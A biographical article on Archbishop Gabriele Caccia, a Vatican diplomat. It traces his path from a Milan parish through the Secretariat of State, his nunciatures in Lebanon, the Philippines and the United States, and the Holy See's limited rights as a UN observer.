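# Archbishop Gabriele Caccia: Vatican diplomat and former Holy See observer at the United Nations

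## From a Milan parish to the Secretariat of State, 1983–2009

Gabriele Giordano Caccia (born in Milan on 24 February 1958) is an Italian Catholic archbishop and a career diplomat of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. Pope Leo XIV appointed him apostolic nuncio, or papal ambassador, to the United States on 7 March 2026, after Cardinal Christophe Pierre resigned at the age limit (Holy See Press Office, *Resignations and Appointments*, 2026). For the previous six years, Caccia led the Holy See's observer mission at the United Nations in New York, where the many subjects he spoke on included disarmament, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. In July 2026 the pope chose the Lebanese-born archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis to succeed him there (O'Connell, *Pope Leo appoints Lebanese-born archbishop as Permanent Observer to the UN*, 2026).

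His posts, in order:

- 1983–1986: assistant priest in the parish of San Giovanni Bosco, Milan
- July 1991–June 1993: attaché at the nunciature (papal embassy) in Tanzania
- June 1993–December 2002: official in the Section for General Affairs of the Secretariat of State, Rome
- 17 December 2002–16 July 2009: Assessor for General Affairs in the same section
- 16 July 2009–12 September 2017: nuncio to Lebanon
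- 12 September 2017–November 2019: nuncio to the Philippines
- 16 January 2020–7 March 2026: Permanent Observer at the United Nations, New York (Pope Francis appointed him on 16 November 2019)
- Since 7 March 2026: nuncio to the United States

Caccia worked under other people until July 2009, including sixteen years in one section of the Vatican's Secretariat of State. He has headed diplomatic missions since then.

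### The Holy See and its envoys

Newspapers use "the Vatican" for two different legal persons. Vatican City State is a territory inside Rome of about 44 hectares, whose sovereignty Italy recognised in the Lateran Treaty of 1929. The Holy See is the pope together with the departments through which he governs the Church worldwide. It is far older than the state and does not depend on it. Between 1870, when Italian troops took Rome, and 1929, the popes ruled no recognised state, but they still exchanged ambassadors with foreign governments. Nuncios represent the Holy See, which also holds the observer's seat at the UN. Caccia therefore works for a church government, and his work includes a good deal that a French or Brazilian ambassador never has to do.

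Catholic Review's *Pope Leo XIV names Archbishop Caccia papal ambassador to United States* defines a nuncio as both the Holy See's ambassador to a government and its representative to the Catholic Church in the same country. As an ambassador, he deals with presidents and foreign ministries, and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations puts nuncios and ambassadors in the same class. As the representative to the Church, he keeps the local bishops and Rome in touch with each other. When a diocese needs a new bishop, he consults others and sends Rome a shortlist, normally of three names. Through these recommendations, he can influence the Church in that country for longer than any government he deals with stays in office.

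Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, gave the size of the Holy See's diplomatic network to De Carolis (2021), in *Inside the Vatican*: 128 nunciatures for the 174 countries with which the Holy See had diplomatic relations, 12 delegations to local Churches, and 17 international organisations. An apostolic delegate deals only with the local Church and has no standing as an ambassador. Since there are fewer nunciatures than countries, some nuncios cover more than one country. Archbishop Bernardito Auza, Caccia's predecessor in New York, left to become nuncio to Spain and Andorra, according to the Holy See Mission's 2019 notice of Caccia's appointment.

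An envoy to an international organisation deals with many governments at once, mostly in meetings and over the wording of texts. Unlike a nuncio, he does not look after a country's bishops or draw up shortlists for new ones. The Holy See keeps observers at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, and at the UN in New York, where its Permanent Observer may speak in the General Assembly but not vote. Caccia has served both as a nuncio and as an envoy to an international organisation, but he took up this work late in his career.

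### Milan, the Academy and Tanzania

Caccia grew up in Cavaria con Premezzo, a small town north-west of Milan. Cardinal Carlo Maria Martini, then archbishop of Milan, ordained him a priest on 11 June 1983, and the diocese assigned him to San Giovanni Bosco, a parish in the crowded Baggio district on the edge of the city. The Italian news agency 9colonne reported that some people who were young there in those years remember a "young and brilliant oratory priest" (an oratory is an Italian parish's youth club). These memories surfaced when he became ambassador in Washington, and recollections on such occasions tend to be kind. Little else about his three years in the parish is on record.

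In 1986 Caccia left parish work and entered the Pontifical Ecclesiastical Academy in Rome, a college founded in 1701 that prepares priests for the Holy See's diplomatic service. In his day the Academy was a residence and professional school that taught practical subjects such as diplomatic history, international law and languages. Its students took their academic degrees at the city's pontifical universities. Riccardo Fontana, another Academy student whose career is covered in the bulletin announcing Caccia's appointment to Lebanon (Holy See Press Office, 2009), took his doctorate in canon law, the Church's own legal system, at the Lateran University. Caccia went to the Jesuits' Gregorian University for a doctorate in theology and a licentiate (a postgraduate degree one step below the doctorate) in canon law. Canon law is practical training for a future nuncio, since much of his work concerns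 dioceses and bishops.

In 2020 Pope Francis added a year of missionary work outside the trainee's home diocese to the course, and in 2025 he made the Academy an institute that grants its own degrees in diplomatic science.

Short biographies differ on Caccia's degrees. A leaflet from St. Matthew's Cathedral in Washington attributes his theology doctorate to the Academy, and 9colonne mentions only "a degree in theology". The Press Office bulletin, which is the Holy See's official record and so the best source, attributes both degrees to the Gregorian. So do the mission's notice and the UN's own biographical note, in UNRIC's *Il nuovo Osservatore permanente della Santa Sede presenta le proprie credenziali al'ONU*. The leaflet's error could well come from a hurried reading of the mission's notice, in which Caccia goes to the Academy, "where he obtained" two degrees "from" the Gregorian.

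Caccia entered the diplomatic service on 1 July 1991. Two other men in the 2009 bulletin, Franco Coppola and Peter Wells, also joined on 1 July, in 1993 and 1999 respectively, so this seems to have been a regular intake date. Auza was at the Academy with Caccia and said in 2019 that they had known each other for more than thirty years.

His first posting was as an attaché at the nunciature in Tanzania, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV names Archbishop Caccia papal ambassador to United States*. Attaché is a beginner's grade, which Fontana held in Indonesia before he became secretary of the nunciature there. Caccia stayed in Tanzania for just under two years. The official notices give the country and the dates but not what he worked on.

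Caccia spent only two years abroad, in one country, before his superiors called him back to headquarters and kept him there. That was very little time abroad for a man who would later run four missions. Coppola, who became a nuncio on the same day as Caccia, had by then worked in Lebanon, Burundi, Colombia and Poland. Renato Boccardo, who entered the service in 1982, had worked in Bolivia, Cameroon and France before he took up a post in Rome.

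### The Substitute's office

On 11 June 1993, ten years to the day after his ordination, Caccia joined the Section for General Affairs of the Secretariat of State, the Vatican department that coordinates the pope's government and runs his diplomacy. John Paul II's *Pastor Bonus* (1988), the constitution that governed the Vatican departments until Francis replaced it in 2022, organised the Secretariat into two sections under a cardinal, the Secretary of State. The Section for Relations with States dealt with governments, negotiated treaties on the Church's position in particular countries, and represented the Holy See at international organisations, while the Section for General Affairs handled nearly all the Secretariat's other work.

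The section handled the pope's daily business and any matter outside the remit of the other departments, whose work it also coordinated. It drafted and sent out papal letters and constitutions, prepared the papers for appointments inside the Vatican, kept the lead seal and the pope's signet ring, ran the Press Office, and collected the Church's worldwide statistics. According to Parolin's interview with De Carolis, it also handled the pope's correspondence in many languages, translated his documents and organised his journeys abroad. It supervised the work of the nuncios, especially their dealings with local Churches, and looked after the foreign ambassadors to the Holy See. In his sixteen years there, Caccia could learn how nunciatures work without being posted to one.

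The head of the section is an archbishop with the title of Substitute, who sees the pope more often than most Vatican officials do. National Catholic Register's *Who Is Pope Leo's New 'Sostituto' for the Secretariat of State?* describes him as in effect the Secretary of State's deputy and notes that he has a regular weekly audience with the pope, where he reports on general affairs and gets decisions approved.

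Caccia began in the office of the Substitute, then Archbishop Giovanni Battista Re. The Press Office bulletin lists him in the "Segreteria del Sostituto" (the Substitute's secretariat) in 1993, and the UN's note calls him "Secretary of the Substitute". Spuntoni (2026), in *Monsignor Caccia, "gemello" di Parolin, nuovo nunzio negli USA*, a critical opinion piece in the Italian Catholic press, calls him Re's private secretary. Spuntoni names no source, but the claim is consistent with the official wording. Such jobs can lead to senior posts. Paolo Rudelli, whom Leo XIV made Substitute in March 2026, was once secretary to Re's successor, Leonardo Sandri.

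### Assessor, 2002–2009

John Paul II promoted Caccia to Assessor for General Affairs on 17 December 2002. The Assessor assists the Substitute and ranks second in the section. The constitution *Pastor Bonus* mentions the post only in saying that the Substitute directs the section "with the help of the assessor". Its four articles on the section's tasks reserve none for him. The Holy See's official profile of the department, *The Secretariat of State*, adds little more than that the Substitute is an archbishop and the Assessor a prelate, a priest of senior rank. The Assessor need not be a bishop, as Aleteia's *Leo XIV makes 2 key appointments to Secretariat of State* (2025) noted when the Nigerian priest Anthony Ekpo took the job, and Caccia became one only when he left the post.

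The Assessor's influence therefore depends on the Substitute. He has no area of responsibility of his own and presumably works on whatever section business the Substitute gives him. Aleteia calls the Assessor the Substitute's "right-hand man", while Winfield (2026), in *Pope Leo names veteran Vatican diplomat as ambassador to the U.S*, calls the post "a key administrative post". Both descriptions are fair, provided that "key" does not imply a power to decide alone. The Assessor ranked below the Substitute, the Secretary of State and the pope.

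All three changed while Caccia was in the job. Sandri was Substitute when Caccia started, and announced John Paul II's death to the crowd in St Peter's Square on 2 April 2005. Under John Paul's 1996 rules, a pope's death ends the term of the Secretary of State and most other heads of department, but the Substitute stays in office and answers to the cardinals until they elect a new pope. The General Affairs section therefore kept its management through the vacancy. Benedict XVI, elected that month, appointed Cardinal Tarcisio Bertone Secretary of State in 2006, and Fernando Filoni, until then a nuncio, replaced Sandri in 2007. More than four of Caccia's six and a half years as Assessor fell under Benedict, although OSV News places his time in the post under John Paul II.

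A new pope, a new Secretary of State and a new Substitute each kept him in his post, which suggests that they found him useful. There is very little public record of what he himself did there. The official biographies give his title and dates but do not connect him with any letter, appointment or decision. Such connections are unlikely, because the pope or a superior signs what the section drafts. The papers from those years are still closed, since the Vatican opens its archives one pontificate at a time and the 2020 opening reached only Pius XII, who died in 1958.

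On 16 July 2009 Benedict XVI named Caccia nuncio to Lebanon and titular archbishop of Sepino. A titular see is a former diocese whose name is given to a bishop who has no diocese to run. Wells, an American with a similar record, replaced him as Assessor. Wells had served in one nunciature, in Nigeria, and then spent seven years in General Affairs.

Spuntoni interprets this as an expulsion. Caccia and Parolin, then the undersecretary in the Section for Relations with States, held two strategic posts, and on this account Bertone promoted both men to get rid of them and put his own stamp on the department. Spuntoni also links the two to Villa Nazareth, a Roman college for gifted students of modest means, and to its patron, the veteran diplomat Cardinal Achille Silvestrini. The timing fits both a purge and an ordinary rotation. Parolin went to Venezuela as nuncio in the same summer, and the July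 bulletin moved several other senior officials as well. Caccia had been Assessor for more than six years, and an embassy is a normal next step from that post. Roberto Campisi, who was Assessor until the end of 2024, left to represent the Holy See at UNESCO. The story of a purge is a guess, because Spuntoni quotes no document or witness to support it.

Benedict ordained Caccia, Parolin, Coppola and two others as bishops at a Mass in St Peter's on 12 September 2009 and thanked them in his homily for their faithful service, Agenzia Fides reported in *Benedict XVI presides Episcopal Ordination of 5 Prelates*. Caccia was 51. He had been a diplomat for eighteen years, sixteen of them in Rome, and had never run an embassy.

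## Nuncio in Lebanon, the Philippines and the United States

### Lebanon, 2009–2017

Caccia's first post as nuncio was in Lebanon, where the embassy stands at Harissa, on a hillside north of Beirut. He held the post for eight years, his longest abroad. Lebanon divides public offices by religion. The president must be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim, and Christians get half the seats in parliament and half the ministries. The Maronites are an Eastern Catholic church, in communion with the pope but with their own patriarch and liturgy. A nuncio in Lebanon therefore deals with a head of state who is always a Catholic, and with a patriarch (Bechara Boutros al-Rai for most of Caccia's term) who has influence in national politics.

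Caccia praised this system in interviews. In late 2014 Angelus News reported his view that Lebanon was not a "democracy of numbers" but a "democracy of common decisions", and that Iraq and Syria could take it as a model. He added that in Lebanon's mixed villages Christians lived beside Sunnis, Shia or Druze, but Sunnis never lived beside Shia, so Christians could act as a bridge. In Vatican Radio's *Nuncio* (2012), he had said of the way Lebanon divides its offices, "There is no discrimination", although a Sunni cannot become president and a Maronite cannot become prime minister. The system also stops working when leaders cannot agree, and by late 2014 Lebanon had been without a president for months.

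The largest public event of his term was Benedict XVI's visit of 14–16 September 2012, the pope's last trip abroad. Benedict came to sign and deliver an apostolic exhortation, a papal document that followed a 2010 synod of the Middle East's bishops. A nuncio helps to plan such a visit and usually houses the pope, and Benedict stayed at Harissa. Caccia's public part in the visit is documented, but not how much of the planning he did himself.

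In Agenzia Fides' *The Apostolic Nuncio Mgr Caccia expectations and scenarios*, published two days before Pope Benedict landed, Caccia described five large vigils around the country and a sixth planned for Beirut, where two processions from Christian districts and two from Muslim ones would meet in a park. He expected some people to seize on one aspect or another of the visit, and asked them to remember that the pope was coming for the whole Middle East and not only for Lebanon's politics. During the visit he gave a short speech thanking Benedict. Five months later, in Vatican Radio's *Papal Nuncio to Lebanon* (2013), he called the trip "a tremendous success". As a host he was likely to praise the visit, so his remark that Makassed, a Sunni educational institution, had just invited him to speak about the exhortation is better evidence of its success.

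After civil war began in neighbouring Syria in 2011, people pressed the Church to take a side. Caccia referred Fides to Benedict's call for an end to the violence and for the international community to bring all the parties into talks. He also repeated Patriarch Rai's statement that Christians did not support authoritarian regimes but feared the dissolution of states, as in Iraq. Opponents of the Syrian government could fairly take this as an argument for leaving it in place, although Caccia said in the same interview that the Church must side with those who seek freedom and human dignity.

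By October 2014 some 1.5 million Syrian refugees had entered Lebanon, a country of about four million people, though the UN refugee agency had registered a little over 1.1 million. Pope Francis called his nuncios in the region to the Vatican for crisis talks from 2 to 4 October. Caccia attended with his colleagues from Jordan, Iraq, Syria, Turkey, Iran and Egypt, and the Holy See's observers at the UN in New York and Geneva. In Vatican Radio's *Apostolic Nuncio to Lebanon shares concerns for region in conflict* (2014), he spoke of the strain of housing, feeding, schooling and caring for the refugees. He said the organisers had meant the talks to focus on the region's Christians, but the nuncios reported that the wars were hurting everyone. Asked about the military coalition against Islamic State, he quoted Francis as saying that the international community had a responsibility to stop the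 aggressor "according to international law".

In this role, Caccia told Rome and the press what was happening in the country. The interviews do not connect him with any particular relief programme. He bluntly told reporters, in an account carried by Angelus News, that the harm to Christians was "collateral damage" of the great powers' policies, and that those powers did not treat the fate of Christians as a priority.

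On 12 November 2015 two suicide bombers killed at least 46 people in Beirut's southern suburbs, where many Shia Muslims live. The Catholic Herald reported that Caccia and the Maronite archbishop of Beirut visited the wounded, all Muslims, at two hospitals four days later. Caccia said he had come to express "friendship and brotherhood".

### The empty presidency, 2014–2016

President Michel Suleiman's term ended in May 2014, and parliament could not elect a successor because too many members stayed away to reach the required two-thirds quorum. The vacancy concerned the Holy See because the Lebanese presidency is the only one in the Arab world reserved for a Christian, and the Christian parties were divided over who should hold it.

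The evidence for what Caccia did about the presidential vacancy varies in quality. Naharnet's *Papal Ambassador Says New President May be Elected 'Soon'* quotes him directly. After sixteen failed sessions of parliament, he told the head of the Maronite League, a lay association, that local, regional and international circumstances were "ripe" for an election. He was wrong, and parliament did not elect a president until 31 October 2016, when it chose Michel Aoun.

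Naharnet's *Vatican Exerting Efforts to End Presidential Impasse* repeats a story from the newspaper An Nahar that Caccia had contacted the ambassadors of several major powers and held talks with Iran's ambassador, Mohammed Fathali. This is plausible because an envoy who wanted a quorum had good reason to talk to Iran, which backs Hezbollah, the Shia party and militia whose members of parliament were among those staying away.

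Naharnet's *Caccia: Presidential Stalemate to End in September* repeats a weaker story from the newspaper al-Liwaa, that Caccia had told the rival parties to expect a president in September and that it would be none of the men named in the press. If he said this, both predictions were wrong, because the election took place in October 2016 and Aoun, who won, had been a leading candidate from the start.

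*Joint Press Statement after Meeting Maronite Patriarch El-Rai*, from the office of the UN special coordinator for Lebanon (UNSCOL), lists "the Apostolic Nuncio" among the diplomats who met the patriarch and called on members of parliament to attend and vote. The statement is undated and does not name the nuncio. It may not refer to Caccia, because the presidency fell vacant again in 2022, under a later nuncio. It does show that a nuncio took part in talks during such a crisis alongside representatives of France, Russia, the United States, the European Union and the Arab League.

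Caccia tried to help but misjudged the timing at least once. No evidence connects him with the deal between Lebanese parties that finally made Aoun president.

### The Philippines, 2017–2019

Francis moved Caccia from Lebanon to Manila on 12 September 2017, eight years to the day after his ordination as a bishop. Christians are a minority in Lebanon, but in the Philippines, according to Naharnet's *Caccia Leaves to Rome as Lebanon Mission Ends*, some 81 per cent of more than 100 million people are Catholic.

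The Church in the Philippines was quarrelling with President Rodrigo Duterte, who had taken office in 2016 and begun a campaign against illegal drugs. By mid-2019, police had killed more than 5,000 people in the campaign, according to the government. Human rights groups put the total death toll far higher. Several bishops condemned the killings. In June 2018 Duterte called God "stupid", and that December he told an audience to kill the country's "useless" bishops. His spokesman explained the December remark as exaggeration.

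On 27 January 2019, two bombs went off during Sunday Mass at the cathedral in Jolo, on a mostly Muslim island in the far south of the Philippines. They killed more than twenty people. Islamic State claimed the attack.

As nuncio in Manila, Caccia had to maintain relations with a president who insulted the Church while supporting the bishops that president was threatening, and he could not easily do both in public. The bishops, as Filipino citizens, could criticise their government, but a foreign ambassador who did so risked losing access to it or even being expelled. Jolo also needed a bishop. Francis had moved the last one to Cotabato in November 2018 and did not name a successor until April 2020, after Caccia had left for New York.

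The career summaries that appeared when Caccia went to Washington do not describe how he handled any of this. The Good Newsroom's *Pope Appoints Archbishop Gabriele Caccia as Apostolic Nuncio to the U.S* (2026), a text from the Holy See's news service, gives the Philippines half a sentence. New York Encounter's *Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*, a speaker's profile from a Catholic cultural festival, gives only the date of his appointment. Such summaries leave out nearly everything an ambassador does, so they are not evidence that he kept quiet, and his presence in Manila at the time does not show that he had a share in the bishops' resistance to Duterte.

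### The United States, since March 2026

Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, named Caccia nuncio in Washington on 7 March 2026. In a statement that day, quoted in *Pope Leo XIV Names Archbishop Gabriele Caccia New Papal Ambassador* (Mares, 2026), Caccia said he was "honored and deeply humbled" to go to the country and the Church where Leo "himself was born and raised". He accepted "with both joy and a sense of trepidation" and called the job a mission "at the service of communion and peace".

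The United States and the Holy See established full diplomatic relations only in 1984, under Ronald Reagan and John Paul II. The United States had diplomats at the papal court from 1848 until 1867, when Congress stopped funding them, partly out of anti-Catholic feeling. In the years between, presidents who wanted contact with the pope relied on personal envoys.

On the day Caccia was appointed nuncio to the United States, Winfield reported that the Trump administration's war in Iran and its crackdown on immigration had strained its ties with the Holy See. The American bishops were also opposing the government's immigration policies. Mares described Caccia as the pope's "key contact" with the administration.

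Pope Leo received Caccia on 9 April, when the pope was making frequent and pointed appeals for peace, according to Rome Reports' *Pope Leo meets with new US papal nuncio amid rumored threats* (2026). Caccia presented his credentials at the White House in early May. Voce Italiana (2026), an Italian-American community site, said his remarks at a reception in the nunciature that week blended "insight with gentle humor". He gave thanks there for the ideals of "freedom, responsibility, and human dignity" in American history.

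House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Southern Baptist, sent Caccia a letter of welcome dated 1 July. Catholic Culture's *House speaker welcomes new nuncio* reported that Johnson noted that nearly 150 members of Congress and six of the nine Supreme Court justices are Catholic. These courtesies don't show what Caccia and American officials have said to each other about Iran.

His dealings with the bishops are much better documented. He gave his first address to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops in Orlando on 10 June. The Pillar's *New nuncio to US bishops* explains that the bishops had a sometimes difficult relationship with Caccia's predecessor, Cardinal Pierre, who had openly criticised them in a 2023 interview. Mares is kinder to Pierre, writing that many bishops respected him for finding candidates who shared Francis's priorities without being divisive. Both accounts can be true, since a bishop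 might approve of Pierre's candidates and still resent being criticised in public.

Caccia told the bishops that parts of their work "can feel isolating", invited them to speak openly with him, and described his own service as "listening, trust, and shared discernment". He gave each of them a booklet with two documents of the Second Vatican Council, one on the Church and one on divine revelation. He also urged them to welcome immigrants, Catholic Review reported. At the same meeting, the conference's president, Archbishop Paul Coakley, recalled the bishops' joint message criticising the policy of sweeping detentions and deportations, while Caccia spoke about how Christians should treat the people it affects.

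In mid-October he spoke at the opening of the G20 Interfaith Forum in Salt Lake City. InfoVaticana's *El nuncio en Estados Unidos reivindica la fidelidad a la propia fe* (2026) reported that he argued dialogue between religions does not require anyone to be less rooted in their own faith.

On 25 October he visited Baltimore, the oldest Catholic diocese in the United States. He said Mass in the basilica, laid a wreath at the tomb of John Carroll, the country's first bishop, and met young missionaries who work with people living on the surrounding streets. In his homily he described love of God and love of neighbour as two sides of one coin. Baltimore's archbishop, William Lori, pointed out that this suited Caccia's motto as a bishop, *Credidimus Caritati* ("We have believed in love"), according to Catholic Standard's *Be witnesses of God's love, nuncio urges Baltimore Catholics*. In an interview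 Caccia passed on Leo's thanks for Americans' prayers after the pope's recent surgery for lung cancer. He said he had also received many messages to pass on to the pope.

The bishops met again in Baltimore in November, two weeks after the midterm elections. Coakley warned in his speech against judging the Church in political terms. Caccia, who spoke on 17 November, talked mainly about the bishops' *ad limina* visits in 2027. Bishops are supposed to make these journeys to Rome every five years to pray at the tombs of the apostles, meet the pope and hold talks with the Vatican departments. According to Catholic Standard's *USCCB president, US nuncio highlight communion, mission in fall meeting's opening addresses*, he borrowed John Paul II's comparison of the exchange between Rome and the dioceses to blood flowing from the heart to the extremities and back.

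He suggested that the bishops prepare by examining themselves. One of his questions was "Have we protected time for prayer amid the demands of administration?" (Catholic World Report, *Apostolic nuncio invokes Blessed Fulton Sheen in speech to U.S. bishops*, 2026). Others were about their priests and their closeness to the poor. He also praised things he had seen since his arrival, including Catholics' care for migrants.

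### How the work differed

Caccia represented the pope to a president in all three countries, but the limits on what he could do differed. In Lebanon a papal envoy could urge politicians to fill the presidency and discuss the matter with Iran's ambassador without causing surprise, but in Washington any such interest in who becomes president would be a scandal. The subjects there are war and migration, and Leo speaks about both himself. Caccia has long been careful to defer to the pope in public. He referred reporters to Benedict on Syria, quoted Francis on Islamic State, and took his definition of peace from Leo in Orlando.

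Lebanon is the only one of the three postings in which Caccia is known to have been involved in a papal visit. Pope Francis toured the Philippines in January 2015, more than two years before Caccia arrived. In the United States, his task for 2027 is to prepare the bishops to visit the pope.

Of the nuncio's duties, the work on new bishops varied most between the three countries. In Lebanon, the Maronite synod elects its own bishops. The Holy See Press Office's *Election of bishop of the Patriarchal Curia of the Church of Antioch* (2025) announced one such election, to a post in the patriarch's administration. The pope must normally assent before a priest elected by the synod can become a bishop, but the nuncio does not draw up the shortlist. In the Philippines, with more than eighty dioceses, and the United States, with nearly two hundred, the pope appoints almost every bishop, and he usually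 starts from the nuncio's list. The Church keeps those lists secret, so outsiders cannot tell which of the new American bishops Caccia recommended.

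## What the Holy See's observer mission can do at the United Nations

Caccia spent six years in New York, between postings in Manila and Washington, leading a mission that has seats in the General Assembly but no vote. The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer State at the United Nations since 6 April 1964. The UN Charter does not provide for observers. The practice began in 1946, when Switzerland sent an observer and the Secretary-General accepted him. Several other non-member states also sent observers, and nearly all of those states later joined the UN. After Switzerland joined in 2002, the Holy See was the only observer state until the Assembly gave Palestine that status in November 2012.

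According to the Holy See Mission's *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer* (2018), the Holy See is an observer by choice, mainly to keep "absolute neutrality in specific political problems". A full member has to take a position, or visibly abstain, on scores of resolutions a year, many of them about particular wars. The Charter also obliges members to carry out Security Council decisions such as sanctions. Nobody knows whether the Holy See would be admitted if it applied, since a new member needs the Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto.

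The Holy See often has higher standing outside the General Assembly. It is a full member of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, according to the preamble to the Assembly's 2004 resolution on the Holy See, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. It is also a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Geneva Conventions, and at a meeting of a treaty's parties it has the same rights as the other parties.

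### The ten points of resolution 58/314

For forty years the mission had very few written rights in the Assembly. It used to publicise its views through press releases, according to UN News' *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN*. On 1 July 2004 the Assembly adopted resolution 58/314, with a ten-point annex on what the Holy See may do, by consensus, meaning that no member asked for a vote. In the Holy See's *Declaration after the adoption of the draft resolution A/58/L.64* (2004), Archbishop Celestino Migliore, then the observer, thanked the Assembly's president for presenting the draft himself and Italy's ambassador for running the consultations. That August the Secretary-General explained in a note how each point would work (United Nations, 2004).

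The Holy See may speak in the general debate, the series of speeches by national leaders that opens each annual session. The mission submits three preferences for the date and time of its speech. On other agenda items, it may speak in the plenary after the last member state on the list. It also has a right of reply, so it can answer a delegate who criticises it. The Assembly's president explains the Holy See's position once, at the start of the session, so the explanation doesn't have to be repeated each time its diplomats speak.

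The Holy See may also have its letters and papers circulated as official Assembly documents. Before 2004 it needed a member state to request this. The same right applies at international conferences that the Assembly convenes.

The Holy See's procedural rights are much narrower. It may raise a point of order only about proceedings that involve the Holy See, and never about the conduct of a vote. It can't appeal against the chair's ruling, or move to adjourn a debate, close it or suspend the meeting. It may co-sponsor a draft resolution only if the text mentions the Holy See and at least one member state also sponsors it. The Assembly acts on such a draft only if a member state asks it to.

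Of these limits, the rule on co-sponsorship probably matters most in daily work. The mission can co-sponsor only drafts that mention the Holy See, and very few Assembly resolutions do. It cannot co-sponsor a draft on nuclear weapons or refugees, even if it suggested much of the wording, and has to find a member state willing to propose its ideas.

The last two points of the annex give the Holy See six seats in the Assembly hall, three in front and three behind, and bar it from voting or putting forward candidates. In its 2019 notice of Caccia's appointment, the Holy See Mission named only three explicit differences from a member state: it cannot vote, initiate resolutions or nominate candidates. The notice overstates the Holy See's rights by leaving out its place at the end of the speakers' list and the limits on its points of order.

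The 2004 note also placed the Holy See just ahead of Palestine, both in the hall and on the speakers' list. That order is out of date. The UN General Assembly's *Admission of new Members to the United Nations* (2024), a resolution of 10 May 2024, seated Palestine among the members in alphabetical order. It also let Palestine submit proposals on any subject, make procedural motions and hold Assembly offices, though Palestine still has no vote. On most subjects Palestine now speaks in the order in which it asks to, but in plenary debates on the "Question of Palestine" it keeps its older place among the first speakers, under the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolution ES-10/23* (2024).

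The Assembly made these changes "on an exceptional basis and without setting a precedent". Neither document mentions the Holy See, which still sits and speaks after the member states. Since September 2024, the Holy See has had fewer rights in the Assembly than the only other observer state.

### Conferences open to "all States"

The Holy See can vote at some UN conferences. When the UN opens a conference to "all States", it invites its own members and the members of its specialised agencies, which are separate organisations linked to the UN. The Holy See qualifies because it belongs to at least one of them, the World Intellectual Property Organization. The United Nations note of 2004 sets out how far its rights then change:

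| | In the General Assembly | In an "all States" conference |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | After the last member state | Same priority as member states |
| Seat | Behind the member states | In alphabetical order among the states |
| Points of order and motions | Only points of order about its own affairs; no motions | No special limits |
| Co-sponsoring drafts | Only texts that mention it, and never alone | No special limits |
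| Voting | No | Yes |
| Candidates | None | Its own or others |

The best-known case is the 2017 conference in New York that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although the Holy See did not get its vote there automatically. The Assembly had encouraged "all Member States" to take part, according to the United Nations' *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons*, but the Holy See is not one. *States discuss rules for nuclear ban negotiations* (Pytlak and Acheson, 2017) reported that some delegations at an organisational meeting on 16 February wanted the rules to admit the Holy See and Palestine. Palestine asked to change "member states" to "states", and Morocco, Iran and Liechtenstein supported the idea. The United Nations' *Provisional rules of procedure* (2017), dated 7 March, still gave one vote to each participating member state and allowed non-members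 only to observe.

The conference adopted its rules "as orally revised" on 27 March, according to the United Nations' *Rapport de la conférence des Nations Unies* (2017). The United Nations' *Rapport de la Commission de vérification des pouvoirs* (2017) lists the Holy See among 77 participating states with formal credentials by 6 July. The next day the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, according to UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*. The conference report lists the Holy See among the states that explained their votes afterwards.

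Christiansen (2017), writing in the Jesuit magazine *America*, reported that the Holy See voted in favour. He traced its voting rights to a procedural vote in late June, but no such vote appears in the official report, and the rights more likely came from the March revision of the rules. He also called this the Holy See's first vote at the UN. That is doubtful because the Holy See could already vote at "all States" conferences and in elections of judges to the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, though it may not have done so.

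Monsignor Simon Kassas (not Archbishop El-Kassis), who led the delegation, warned the conference that no nuclear-armed state would disarm if that left it weaker in conventional forces. None of the nuclear-armed states had taken part. The Holy See signed and ratified the treaty on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature. Caccia, who had just left Lebanon for Manila, had no known role in any of this, but the treaty was one of the texts his mission later defended in New York.

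### Statements, negotiations and reservations

In 2019 the mission said it was staffed by Holy See diplomats, local priests, religious sisters and lay attachés, and advised by more than 40 outside experts. About 25 young people a year interned there. The UN may hold a dozen meetings in a day, so a team this small has to choose where to speak.

Under Caccia, the mission spoke mainly in the Assembly's plenary meetings and committees, including the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The mission also follows the commissions on social questions that report to the Economic and Social Council. It speaks in open debates of the Security Council, but the Council decides whom to invite, and resolution 58/314 gives the Holy See no right to speak there. The mission also holds discussions at UN headquarters, often with friendly governments or Catholic organisations.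 These events can draw attention to a subject, but they are not part of the Assembly's decision-making.

Much of the work takes place before a public meeting, when diplomats negotiate the wording of a draft. Because the General Assembly adopts many texts by consensus, a delegation without a vote can still have some influence if a member state takes up its objection. If the disputed words stay in, the Holy See can state a reservation, a formal declaration of how it understands them or why it does not accept them.

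It did this with the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration on development, peace and technology that the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. Cardinal Parolin addressed the UN's Summit of the Future the next day. In the text published by the Holy See Mission (2024), he took note of the Pact's adoption and stated reservations about two sets of terms. The Holy See reads "sexual and reproductive health" and "reproductive rights" as referring to a holistic idea of health that does not include abortion or access to it. It understands "gender" as grounded in biological sex, male or female.

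A reservation to a treaty can change a state's obligations under it. The Pact is not a treaty and does not bind states in that way, so the Holy See's reservations changed neither obligations nor the text. They are still useful because UN negotiators like to reuse language from earlier texts, arguing that everyone has already accepted it. The Holy See can point to the statement of 23 September and reply that it never accepted the usual reading.

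Parolin's speech also shows that a Holy See statement at the UN is not necessarily Caccia's. The Secretary of State, or Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher, who heads the Section for Relations with States, usually comes to New York for the high-level meetings in September and speaks in place of the resident observer. Both men ranked above Caccia. Popes come less often. They have visited five times, most recently when Francis came in September 2015. In September 2020, during Caccia's first year, Francis addressed the Assembly by video because of the pandemic. An observer's staff may help prepare such speeches.

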